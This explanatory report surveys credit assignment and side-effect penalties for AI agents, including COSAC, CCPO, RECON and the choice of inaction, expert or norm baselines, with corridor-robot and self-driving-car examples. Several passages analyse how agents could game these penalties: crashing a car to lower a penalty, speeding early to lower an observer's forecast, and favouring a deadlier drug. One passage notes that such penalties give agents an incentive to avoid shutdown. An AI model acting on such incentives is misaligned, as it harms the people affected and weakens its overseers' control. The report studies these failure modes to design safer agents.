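Suppose the corridor robot parks half the time, the person then chooses a route, and the team's score is the 2 points saved by parking minus the harm. The signals, calculated here, are:

| Robot's choice | Team's score | Signal with the person's route fixed | Signal if the person can respond |
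|---|---|---|---|
| Park | −4 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Stay out | 0 | +0.5 | +2 |

If the robot parks, the person detours. Holding the detour fixed, parking scores −4 and staying out would score −5. The average is −4.5, and subtracting it from the actual score gives the robot +0.5. If the robot stays out, the person uses the corridor. Holding that route fixed, staying out scores 0 and parking would score −1. The average is −0.5, so the robot again gets +0.5. It therefore has no reason to prefer either choice, although parking lowers the team's score by 4 points.

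The earlier proof that subtracting a term leaves the average update unchanged assumes that the term does not depend on the agent's action. The proof does not apply when the term depends on the person's route and the route depends on the agent's action. The sequential version restores this independence because its subtracted term uses only what happened before the agent's turn.

Deshmukh and colleagues' algorithm, COSAC, estimates the signal without additional tests of the team's work. It approximates the team's reward as a sum of separate contributions φ₁ + φ₂ + …, one per agent, which it fits to a batch of past runs. Earlier agents' contributions cancel, and the signal splits into two parts:

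- The direct effect is φₖ(aₖ) minus the average of φₖ over agent k's policy.
- The downstream effect is the sum, over all later agents j, of E[φⱼ | a₁, …, aₖ] − E[φⱼ | a₁, …, aₖ₋₁].

In the corridor, parking contributes 2 − 1 = 1 by itself and the detour contributes −5. The direct effect of parking is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the downstream effect is −5 − (−2.5) = −2.5. These two effects add up to the −2 in the table.

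COSAC estimates the downstream effect by letting the later agents continue from each point many times and scoring the results with the fitted contributions. The two parts can be hard to separate. If the person detours every time the robot parks, past runs can't show whether the parking or the detour caused the loss, although the sum of the two effects is still right.

Deshmukh and colleagues first tested COSAC on artificial problems where they could calculate the correct signal exactly. With 16 agents, COSAC's squared error was about one-thirtieth that of the shared-reward method, which gives every agent the team's reward, and about half that of the replay method from *The Trace Is the State*. With ten agents and an equal budget of reward evaluations, regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward, on a normalized scale) was 0.102 for COSAC, 0.125 for the shared-reward method and 0.273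 for the replay method. The replay method did worst because replays used up much of its budget. With two agents, the shared-reward method did slightly better than COSAC.

These gains probably come more from reduced noise than from counting later agents' reactions. Deshmukh and colleagues tested a simpler version without the downstream effect. It did as well as the full version, or slightly better, when later agents had no systematic tendency to follow earlier ones. The full version did better once the setting that controls this tendency reached 10, and its lead was larger at 20. The regret figures above are averages over settings of 0, 1 and 2.

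They also trained teams of small language models. On ten science questions, four models answered in turn and earned a reward for agreeing on the correct answer. COSAC cut the average shortfall during training by 17% compared with the shared reward. On ten programming tasks, where the models acted as planner, implementer, reviewer and finalizer, it cut the shortfall by 61%, but one task accounted for 81% of the improvement. Without that task, the reduction was 24%. In 22 of 30 matched runs, the two methods ended with the same reward, so the benefit was mostly faster learning.

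The sum of separate contributions can be a poor approximation. In a game where the reward depended on whether two agents' choices were both odd or both even, COSAC did worse than using the shared reward, with a regret of 0.144 against 0.104. Adding a term for every pair of choices lowered COSAC's regret to 0.084, but the number of terms grows quickly with team size.

### Removing one of two language models

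The method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, called CCPO, keeps the other agents fixed when it removes one. In its Thinker and Solver pairs, this means the Solver keeps the same policy but can give a different answer. If the answer also stayed fixed, deleting the Thinker's notes would change nothing and the Thinker would never get credit. CCPO therefore lets the other agent react, as the sequential aristocrat utility does, but it compares the Thinker's notes with no notes instead of with the Thinker's usual notes.

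If the Solver gets the right answer both with and without the Thinker's notes, the Thinker's credit is 0, so it can't earn rewards for notes that make no difference. Misleading notes get negative credit.

CCPO's measured advantage is small. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, pairs trained with it beat pairs trained on a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four base models. Results on other problem sets were mixed. On a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 20% to 35% for one model but fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. With a different learning algorithm, accuracy on the 500 problems for one model was 84.4% with CCPO and 87.0% with the shared reward. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used more calls to the answer checker.

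Deleting the notes at test time lowered the trained Solvers' accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 points across three models, so the Solvers did use them. CCPO's estimate needs only one extra kind of run, in which the Thinker is absent, but according to the paper, removing one agent can give a biased estimate when the agents' contributions interact strongly.

### When removing one agent changes nothing

Suppose two robots park in the same corridor and either one is enough to block it. If we remove one robot, the other still blocks the corridor, so each robot's penalty is 0 even though the harm is 1. Letting people react doesn't help, because they face a blocked corridor with or without that robot.

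Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem in elections in *Responsibility and Blame*. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single voter made the difference. They therefore define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other things that would have to change before that voter's choice became decisive. In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1.

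Either robot becomes decisive if the other leaves, so one change is enough and each has a responsibility of 1/2. These figures don't always add up to 1. They total 11/6 in the 11–0 vote and 6 in the 6–5 vote, so a designer can't use them directly as shares of a penalty.

The method also separates real causes from backups. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it before Billy's arrives. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a responsibility of 1/2 and Billy 0, if the model records whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, if the person turns back at the first robot and never reaches the second, only the first robot would be responsible under a detailed enough model.

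In their terms, blame also depends on what an agent knows. For example, if ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which, the marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Removal can also under-penalize agents when each adds a little harm. Suppose N robots in a corridor cause a penalty of ln(N + 1), which rises more slowly as the corridor fills. Removing one robot lowers the penalty by ln(N + 1) − ln N.

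| Robots | Total penalty | Saved by removing one | Sum of all charges | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 74% |
| 10 | 2.40 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 40% |
| 100 | 4.62 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 22% |

The charges never add up to more than 1, however large the total penalty becomes.

This can keep a team from reaching a better joint outcome. Suppose ten robots are in the corridor and each would lose 0.2 by taking another route. Leaving would lower a robot's penalty by only 0.095, which is less than 0.2, so every robot stays. The team then loses 2.40, whereas it would lose 2.00 if all ten left. Giving every robot the team's score as its reward doesn't solve the problem either, because one robot's departure would still reduce the team's loss from the corridor by only 0.095.

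The Shapley value would divide the full penalty equally among the identical robots, at 0.24 each. That is more than a robot loses by taking the other route, so each robot has a reason to switch. But the reward is no longer factored, because the first robot to switch lowers the team's score by 0.105. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of robots, since ten robots form 1,024 possible groups.

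### Sharing blame with RECON

RECON, the algorithm by Rustagi and Saisubramanian, also divides the whole penalty among the robots, but each robot's share depends on how far that robot alone could have lowered the penalty. For ten identical robots with the logarithmic penalty, each robot's share is 0.24, the same as its Shapley value.

The two methods differ when some robots are not involved in the harm. Suppose two robots stand in a corridor, either of which would block it alone, and a third stands elsewhere. None of the three could lower the penalty by acting alone, so RECON gives them all the same share. The results below follow from the definitions and assume a total harm of 1.

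| Method | First blocker | Second blocker | Uninvolved robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| RECON | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

RECON can't tell a redundant cause from no cause at all, because it never considers what would happen if two robots changed together.

Like a classic difference reward, RECON holds the other robots fixed. This suits the problems that Rustagi and Saisubramanian study, where each robot's movements and task rewards depend only on its own state and actions. RECON represents people affected by the robots only as a number in the penalty. If a blocked worker took a detour and broke a lamp, RECON would count the damage only if the designer had included it in that number.

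The robots first plan their tasks without considering side effects. RECON then divides the penalty for the combined plan, and the robots plan again with their own shares as a secondary goal, after the task. Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested it in three simulated settings, using a logarithmic penalty because an eleventh robot in a blocked corridor makes little difference:

- Underwater robots collect chemical samples, and several robots carrying samples near coral can damage it.
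- Kitchen robots make soup and clean up, and food must stay away from the garbage bins.
- Warehouse robots move shelves, and several large shelves in one narrow corridor get in the way of workers.

When half the robots were allowed to change their plans, RECON produced lower penalties than the other methods in all three settings. It was somewhat slower than a difference reward. With 100 robots, RECON took 12.4 minutes in the warehouse and 205 in the kitchen, while the difference reward took 10.0 and 174.

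Rustagi and Saisubramanian also ran the underwater task with two real wheeled robots on an indoor map where the robots couldn't completely avoid side effects. The table gives the share of states with side effects and the standard deviations.

| Method | Side-effect encounters |
|---|---|
| Original plans, ignoring side effects | 40.3% ± 5.4 |
| Modified difference reward | 38.9% ± 6.7 |
| Modified considerate reward | 46.8% ± 4.8 |
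| RECON with learned generalization | 10.3% ± 5.3 |

The difference reward barely improved on the original plans, but this doesn't test removal or a null action, because Rustagi and Saisubramanian changed the reward to use the same kind of alternatives as RECON, varying only features relevant to side effects. Their version subtracts the penalty of the worst alternative, whereas RECON uses the best. Suppose a robot carries a small shelf, with a penalty of 4, when it could have carried a large one, with a penalty of 10, or nothing, with a penalty of 0. Subtracting the best alternative's penalty gives 4, but subtracting the worst's gives −6, so the robot gets credit for a harmful load because a worse one was possible.

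The version of RECON in this test also used supervised learning to extend the penalties to situations the original plans had never reached, and it trained on the alternatives as well. The difference reward had no such extension, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap came from the way RECON divides blame.

The considerate reward did worse than the original plans, but Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues developed it for a single learning agent, with everyone else acting after that agent finishes. Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted it to robots that act at the same time. They suggest that the shared penalty was small with only two robots, which made each robot less careful.

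## When doing nothing is a bad default

A cleaning robot that stops moving does little damage, but a self-driving car that stops steering will soon crash. If an impact measure uses inaction as the car's baseline, it compares the car's actions with a crash, and almost anything else the car does looks harmless. Researchers have suggested several replacements for inaction, each of which requires a decision about what counts as normal behaviour.

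### Coffee on a winding road

Suppose a self-driving car is carrying an open cup of coffee along a winding road. Turning carefully keeps the coffee in the cup, while turning sharply spills it on the seat, a harm of 1. If the car does nothing, its wheels stay straight and it leaves the road at the next bend, a harm of 100.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each turn with leaving the road. Under the truncated rule, both turns get a penalty of 0 because both do less harm than a crash, so the car can spill coffee at every bend without a penalty. Under the absolute rule, the careful turn gets a penalty of 100, the sharp turn 99 and the crash 0, so the penalty is lower for spilling the coffee than for keeping it in the cup, and lowest for crashing.

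Inaction rollouts don't fix this. After a sharp turn, the simulated car takes no further action and leaves the road at the next bend. In the comparison future, the car has already crashed. The coffee spills onto the seat in both futures, so the spill adds nothing to the penalty.

The signed rule does better over a whole trip because its penalties add up to the difference between the actual harm and the harm under inaction from the start. When the car parks, the forecast harm falls from 100 to 0 if the coffee is still in the cup, but only to 1 if it has spilled. The truncated rule ignores falls in the forecast, so this difference doesn't affect its penalty.

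A one-step difference reward with a null default would favor careful turns, but it would also reward the car for seeking out roads with more bends, just as it rewarded the robot for staying on the ledge.

### Parked cars and moving cars

Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction is often unsafe in tasks that need continuous control. They say the problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, because the car is already moving when the comparison starts. If the car was parked when the agent was switched on, inaction from the start leaves it parked with the coffee in the cup. A careful trip then gets no penalty, and a spill gets a penalty of 1 under all three rules.

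Vika (Victoria Krakovna, 2020) describes a similar case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car on a straight road accelerates from rest toward a red light and a pedestrian crossing the road, then keeps a constant speed unless the agent acts. As with the open door, inaction rollouts penalize the agent for the predicted harm when the car accelerates, whether or not it stops later. Once the car reaches the light, driving on adds no penalty, while stopping probably would. The inaction baseline, in which the car stays parked and the pedestrian is unharmed, does give the agent a reason to stop.

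But inaction from the start also fails if the agent takes over a moving car from a human driver, as Lindner and colleagues note. If the agent had done nothing from that moment, the car would have crashed at the first bend, so the baseline contains a crashed car for the rest of the trip.

Under the truncated rule, the agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee or scraping a guard rail, because a wreck is worse than either. Under the absolute rule, it gets a penalty at every step the car is intact. After collecting its reward for the trip, it has a reason to crash the car, just as the agent in the Vase world had a reason to put the vase back on the belt. The same drive can therefore get opposite penalties depending on whether someone switched the agent on in a garage or on a motorway.

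The inaction baseline also depends on how much time has passed since the start, so it is awkward to use with standard learning algorithms that expect rewards to depend only on the current state and action. Vika suggests calculating a single penalty at the start by simulating the agent's whole policy and comparing the result with a simulation of inaction. This removes the need to track time, but if the agent has just been handed control of a car on a winding road, the simulation of inaction would still end in a crash.

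### A safe policy written by experts

Krakovna and colleagues treat the null action as only one possible baseline policy, so a designer can keep the structure of an inaction baseline but replace the null action with another policy.

The table shows how much this matters at one bend. The figures were calculated for this report and compare harm immediately after the turn. Each cell lists the penalties for a careful turn, a sharp turn and leaving the road, in that order.

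| Default | Average harm of the default | Truncated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 100, 99, 0 |
| Expert policy that turns carefully | 0 | 0, 1, 100 | 0, 1, 100 |
| Weak driver that spills half the time | 0.5 | 0, 0.5, 99.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 99.5 |
| Agent's own policy, which spills one time in ten | 0.1 | 0, 0.9, 99.9 | 0.1, 0.9, 99.9 |

The expert policy gives the best results. It does no harm at the bend, so the truncated and absolute rules both penalize each action by the amount of harm it does.

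If the designer uses rollouts, the expert policy has to drive the car in both simulated futures. If it drives only in the comparison future, the simulated car still leaves the road after every real turn. The penalty is then about 100 whether the turn was careful or sharp.

Lindner and colleagues consider such a policy one possible approach, but warn that designing it can take a long time and isn't always feasible. The policy has to be safe in every situation the agent might reach. "Pull over and stop" may work on a country road, for example, but not in a tunnel. They regard safe baselines for continuous control as an open problem that researchers must solve before they can use impact measures in these applications.

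Even a safe default policy may not be neutral. If the default is to pull over, continuing to the destination departs from it, and an absolute penalty could discourage the car from finishing its trip. Pulling over for an ambulance is a departure if the default is to stay in the lane. Experts can usually agree that neither policy crashes the car, but they still have to decide which one counts as having no impact.

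### What happens by default and what should happen

In the comments on Vika's post, adamShimi asked if an impact measure should depend on whether the baseline is good or bad. The baseline can be something that should not happen, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Perhaps an agent should be free to change a bad baseline and be penalized only for changing a good one.

Vika replied that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. It is used to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause, so that the agent has no reason to interfere with them. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input about each environment, which impact measures are generally designed to avoid.

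The reader answered that letting someone die by doing nothing feels different from letting someone live by doing nothing. Vika said that impact measures don't account for such judgements. If a person would have died even if nobody had deployed the agent, the death isn't part of the agent's impact.

This defends the inaction baseline well, but the stepwise baseline less well. In the red-light example, the pedestrian would be in no danger if nobody had deployed the agent. The collision becomes the default only because the agent accelerated, but the stepwise baseline treats this danger like one created by somebody else. Vika's post recommends a version of the inaction baseline for this reason.

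The reader then suggested comparing both possible next states with the current one. Killing a pedestrian would presumably be a much bigger change than braking. Turner, who joined the discussion, liked the idea but said it gives agents a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. If a running agent that could stay on let someone switch it off, it would lose much of its ability to pursue goals, so an attainable utility penalty would count shutdown as a large change.

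### A deliberately less capable driver

In the same discussion, Turner also proposed training a "dumber" policy and using it in place of the null action at each step. Attainable utility preservation would then improve on that policy while staying close to it. Turner thought this might help encode what should normally happen.

The proposal is attractive because nobody has to write a driving policy by hand. A basic driver could learn to stay on the road without learning to plan a route or gain control over anything else. The agent would get no penalty for steering normally, but would get one for using its greater abilities in ways that changed what it could do later.

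The weak driver has to be competent enough to avoid accidents, though, and any harm it does becomes part of the default. In the table, a weak driver spills the coffee at half of the bends. The truncated penalty for a spill falls to 0.5. The absolute penalty is 0.5 whether the agent spills or turns carefully, so it no longer gives the agent a reason to turn carefully. If the weak driver spilled more than half the time, the absolute penalty would be lower for spilling than for turning carefully.

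Training the weak driver also requires a reward. If it learns from the task reward alone, it may learn to cause side effects that the reward doesn't penalize. For example, a delivery car rewarded only for speed might cut across a lawn even if it is a poor driver. If that driver were the baseline, the damaged lawn would count as normal. The designer could restrict the weak driver to a narrow skill, such as staying in its lane, but then someone has to choose the skill, as with the expert policy.

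### What people expected the agent to do

Another online discussion was about how people judge impact in everyday life. One participant described a crowded bus ride where one stranger steps on a passenger's foot and another steals the passenger's wallet. To find the first stranger's impact, we can imagine the same ride with that stranger doing nothing. The foot is unhurt, but the wallet is still stolen.

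A second participant suggested comparing what the stranger did with what the passenger had expected. On the bus, this gives the same answer as comparing it with doing nothing, because passengers don't usually expect a particular stranger to hurt or rob them. The two baselines give different answers for drivers on a road. If we measure each driver's impact against doing nothing, we compare normal traffic with traffic in which all the other drivers are unconscious. There would be accidents everywhere, so drivers would have an enormous impact on one another by staying awake. If we compare their behaviour with what people expect, normal driving has almost no impact, while a driver who falls unconscious has a large one.

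The first participant agreed that stepwise inaction gives the wrong answer here, and suggested imagining that the other driver had never left the garage. The second replied that a training episode has a start, but it isn't clear when a person's period of inaction should begin. Staying in the garage also gives an odd result if we apply it to every driver. The roads would always be empty, so we would have to say that one impact of traffic is that nobody can drive at 120 miles per hour.

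The first participant objected that the expectation baseline requires a lot of subjective information from people. That information may be inconsistent, since someone can be surprised by an action and still think they should have seen it coming. The second participant conceded that there was no clear way to turn the idea into code. The baseline was meant to predict what people would call impactful, and it might not be the right comparison for a penalty that has to prevent catastrophes.

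In the coffee example, using the passenger's expectation of a smooth ride as the baseline gives the same penalties as using the expert policy, but doesn't require an expert. This works well in ordinary traffic because what drivers usually do, what others predict and what the rules require are mostly the same. It is less clear which to use when they differ.

### The agent's own habits

The aristocrat utility's default is the agent's own average behaviour, so a competent driver is never compared with a wreck. In the table, the agent spills coffee at one bend in ten, so the penalty for a spill is 0.9 under both rules, close to the true harm of 1. This default is good as long as the agent already drives well.

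*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* gives some evidence that this kind of default works for learning. The default in its method can be random behaviour, a fixed reference policy or the agent's own policy, and the paper uses the agent's own policy throughout training. In one test, only the first of 100 actions affected the final reward, and the standard deviation of the noise was ten times that effect. The new method learned the right action in every run, while REINFORCE and PPO, two widely used policy gradient methods, did so in about 58% and 5% of runs.

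Part of this advantage comes from using the same random events in the real and counterfactual episodes, so that much of the noise cancels. In a related test without noise, several other methods did as well or better. The results therefore support using counterfactual comparisons for learning, but they don't isolate the benefit of using the agent's own policy. The method also needs a simulator that can return to earlier states.

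As a measure of harm, this default has the same defect as it had for the robot that habitually broke the vase. If the car came to spill coffee at nine bends out of ten, the truncated penalty for a spill would fall to 0.1. This defect is separate from the self-consistency problem and would remain even if the policy stopped changing.

### Habit, forecast and norm

When people say that a car was "expected" to do something, they may mean that the car usually does it, that an observer predicted it, or that the car ought to do it. The following example, worked out for this report, shows how these meanings differ.

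Suppose the speed limit is 50 km/h. A car drives at 70 on 90% of its trips and at 50 on the other 10%. We count each km/h above the limit as a harm of 1, so a trip at 70 has a harm of 20 and a trip at 50 has a harm of 0. The penalty is the average over the speeds that the default allows.

| What "expected" means | Truncated, at 70 | Truncated, at 50 | Absolute, at 70 | Absolute, at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
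| Habit | 2 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Forecast by someone who knows the car | 2 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Forecast by a newcomer who sees a 10% chance of speeding | 18 | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Norm: obey the limit | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

If the default is the car's habit, speeding is close to the zero point. An absolute penalty then discourages the car from slowing down, because it penalizes a lawful trip 16 points more than a fast one. A truncated penalty doesn't discourage slowing down, but it penalizes speeding by only 2 points, so the car keeps speeding if the time saved is worth 5 points per trip. With the norm as the default, the penalty for speeding is 20 points, which outweighs the time saved.

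A signed score would avoid the problem, since a fast trip scores 20 worse than a lawful one whatever the default is.

A forecast by someone who knows the car well gives the same results as the car's habit. The newcomer's forecast is much closer to the norm, but only because the newcomer wrongly believes that the car rarely speeds, and that belief will change. Suppose the belief carries as much weight as ten observed trips, one of them fast. After seeing 90 trips, 81 of them fast, the newcomer will put the probability of speeding at (1 + 81)/(10 + 90), or 82%. The penalty for speeding will have fallen from 18 to 3.6, which is less than the value of the time saved.

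An agent that plans ahead could exploit this by speeding often at first, accepting the early penalties so that later speeding is penalized less. It could also announce in advance that it was going to speed, if the observer would believe it. A designer can prevent both by fixing the forecast before the agent starts, but then the forecast no longer reflects what people expect.

The norm is the only default in the table that penalizes habitual speeding in full, and its penalty doesn't fall as the car's reputation gets worse. But someone has to write the norm and decide how to apply it. A speed limit of 50, for example, is a maximum. If the designer treated it as a target and penalized every departure, the car would get a penalty for slowing to 30 in fog. And although traffic laws cover speed in detail, none specifies how gently to turn when there is coffee in the car.

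The deviation measure, instead of the baseline, could supply some of this information. Stuart Armstrong argued in the comments on Vika's post that the pedestrian example shows why an agent needs to know what its effects mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad but making a pigeon fly away is fine. Vika replied that the example was about whether the agent has a reason to undo an effect. The deviation measure accounts for the size of the effect, and hitting a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon.

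Another commenter, Koen Holtman, doubted that counting lost options could reproduce people's particular views about the lives of humans, cats and pigeons. Vika agreed that impact measures probably need some of this information, but thought agents might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world.

Observation may work for pigeons and pedestrians, but it is less reliable for speeding. If most drivers on a road go 70, an agent that watches them learns how fast people usually drive but not what the speed limit is. It would need other evidence, such as road signs or fines, to learn that people disapprove of driving that fast even though they usually do it.

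### Default actions in definitions of harm

The same dispute arises when researchers define harm. Richens and colleagues define it by comparing an action with a default action. They discuss an example in which Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, although he would have been happier with them. If we compare her decision with giving him the clubs, Alice has harmed Bob, but most people would say that she only failed to benefit him. A default action of giving nothing produces that answer, because Alice's decision then matches the default and the harm is zero.

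The golf club example seems easy because people don't usually give each other golf clubs and have no duty to. But suppose Alice has given Bob an expensive present every year for ten years, and this year gives him nothing. If the default is what she usually does or would be expected to do, it is a present, and she has harmed Bob. If the default is what she owes him, it may still be nothing, in which case she hasn't harmed him. A promise to give him the clubs would change what she owes him.

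Richens and colleagues suggest using standard clinical practice as the default in negligence cases. A doctor who follows standard practice can then never count as causing harm, because the doctor's action is being compared with itself. If a patient dies of an unexpected reaction to the standard drug, the doctor did no harm by this measure, even though the patient would have lived without the drug.

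The difference is larger if the guidelines are poor. Suppose an illness is unpleasant but never fatal. The standard drug kills 5% of patients, and a newer drug that works equally well kills 1%, none of whom would have died from the standard drug.

| Default action | Harm of the standard drug | Harm of the newer drug |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 5% | 1% |
| Standard drug | 0% | 1% |

If the standard drug is the default, only the newer, safer drug counts as doing harm. This can change which drug an AI chooses if it uses Richens and colleagues' objective, which subtracts λ times the harm from ordinary well-being. If well-being is minus the percentage of patients who die, the standard drug scores −5 and the newer drug scores −1 − λ. For any λ above 4, the AI prefers the standard drug, which kills five times as many people. If the default is no treatment, the AI prefers the newer drug for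 every λ.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm*, which Chockler and Halpern wrote with Sander Beckers, avoids this result by using a default level of well-being that someone still has to set. If that level is survival, a patient's death falls below it whichever drug is standard. A doctor who followed the guidelines may still have harmed the patient, though we might not blame the doctor.

One defence of default actions is that the doctor's case contains two questions. One is whether the drug harmed the patient, with no treatment as the default, and the other is whether the doctor was negligent, with standard practice as the default. The answers can differ without contradiction. This seems right for an inquiry after the event, because investigators can choose the default that fits their question. It is less helpful for training an agent, because the designer has to choose a default before knowing which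 questions will matter.

### Normality in credit and blame

The "normality" property in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, released in July 2026, gives less credit to actions that the agent's policy would have taken anyway. The paper's wording is more general: "Actions against more probable baseline policies get more credit." This means that an action that improves on an alternative should get more credit when the agent was more likely to have taken that alternative.

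The formal version gives a probability a plus sign when the action improves on the alternative and a minus sign when it makes things worse. The property therefore covers blame as well as credit. For a single decision, the method's credit is the actual score minus the average score under the baseline policy. If a trip's score is minus the number of km/h above the limit, the speeding example gives:

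| Driver | Credit for speeding | Credit for obeying the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds on 90% of trips | −2 | +18 |
| Speeds on 10% of trips | −18 | +2 |

The habitual speeder gets a ninth of the blame that the usually careful driver gets for speeding, and nine times the credit for obeying the limit. This would be strange as a legal or moral judgement, but it does no harm as a learning signal, because both drivers still score 20 points higher by obeying the limit than by speeding.

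The property makes more sense as part of an explanation. The method builds on *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025), which aims to explain why an outcome occurred. Following the philosopher David Lewis, the paper treats an explanation as a summary of an event's causal history. A summary has to leave things out, and unusual events are often the most informative to keep. If a careful driver speeds once and has an accident, the speeding is a natural explanation. If a driver speeds every day and has an accident on the one day the road is icy, people may mention the ice first, even though the accident might not have happened at a lawful speed.

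But "normal" can mean either common or proper, and formal theories of causation often allow both meanings. Two people can agree on every fact about an accident and still name different causes because they disagree about what was normal. Users of the Shapley method make a similar choice when they pick a baseline. Using the driver's own policy treats whatever the driver usually does as normal. A fixed reference policy that always obeys the speed limit would instead give each fast trip a credit of −20, no matter how often the driver had sped before.
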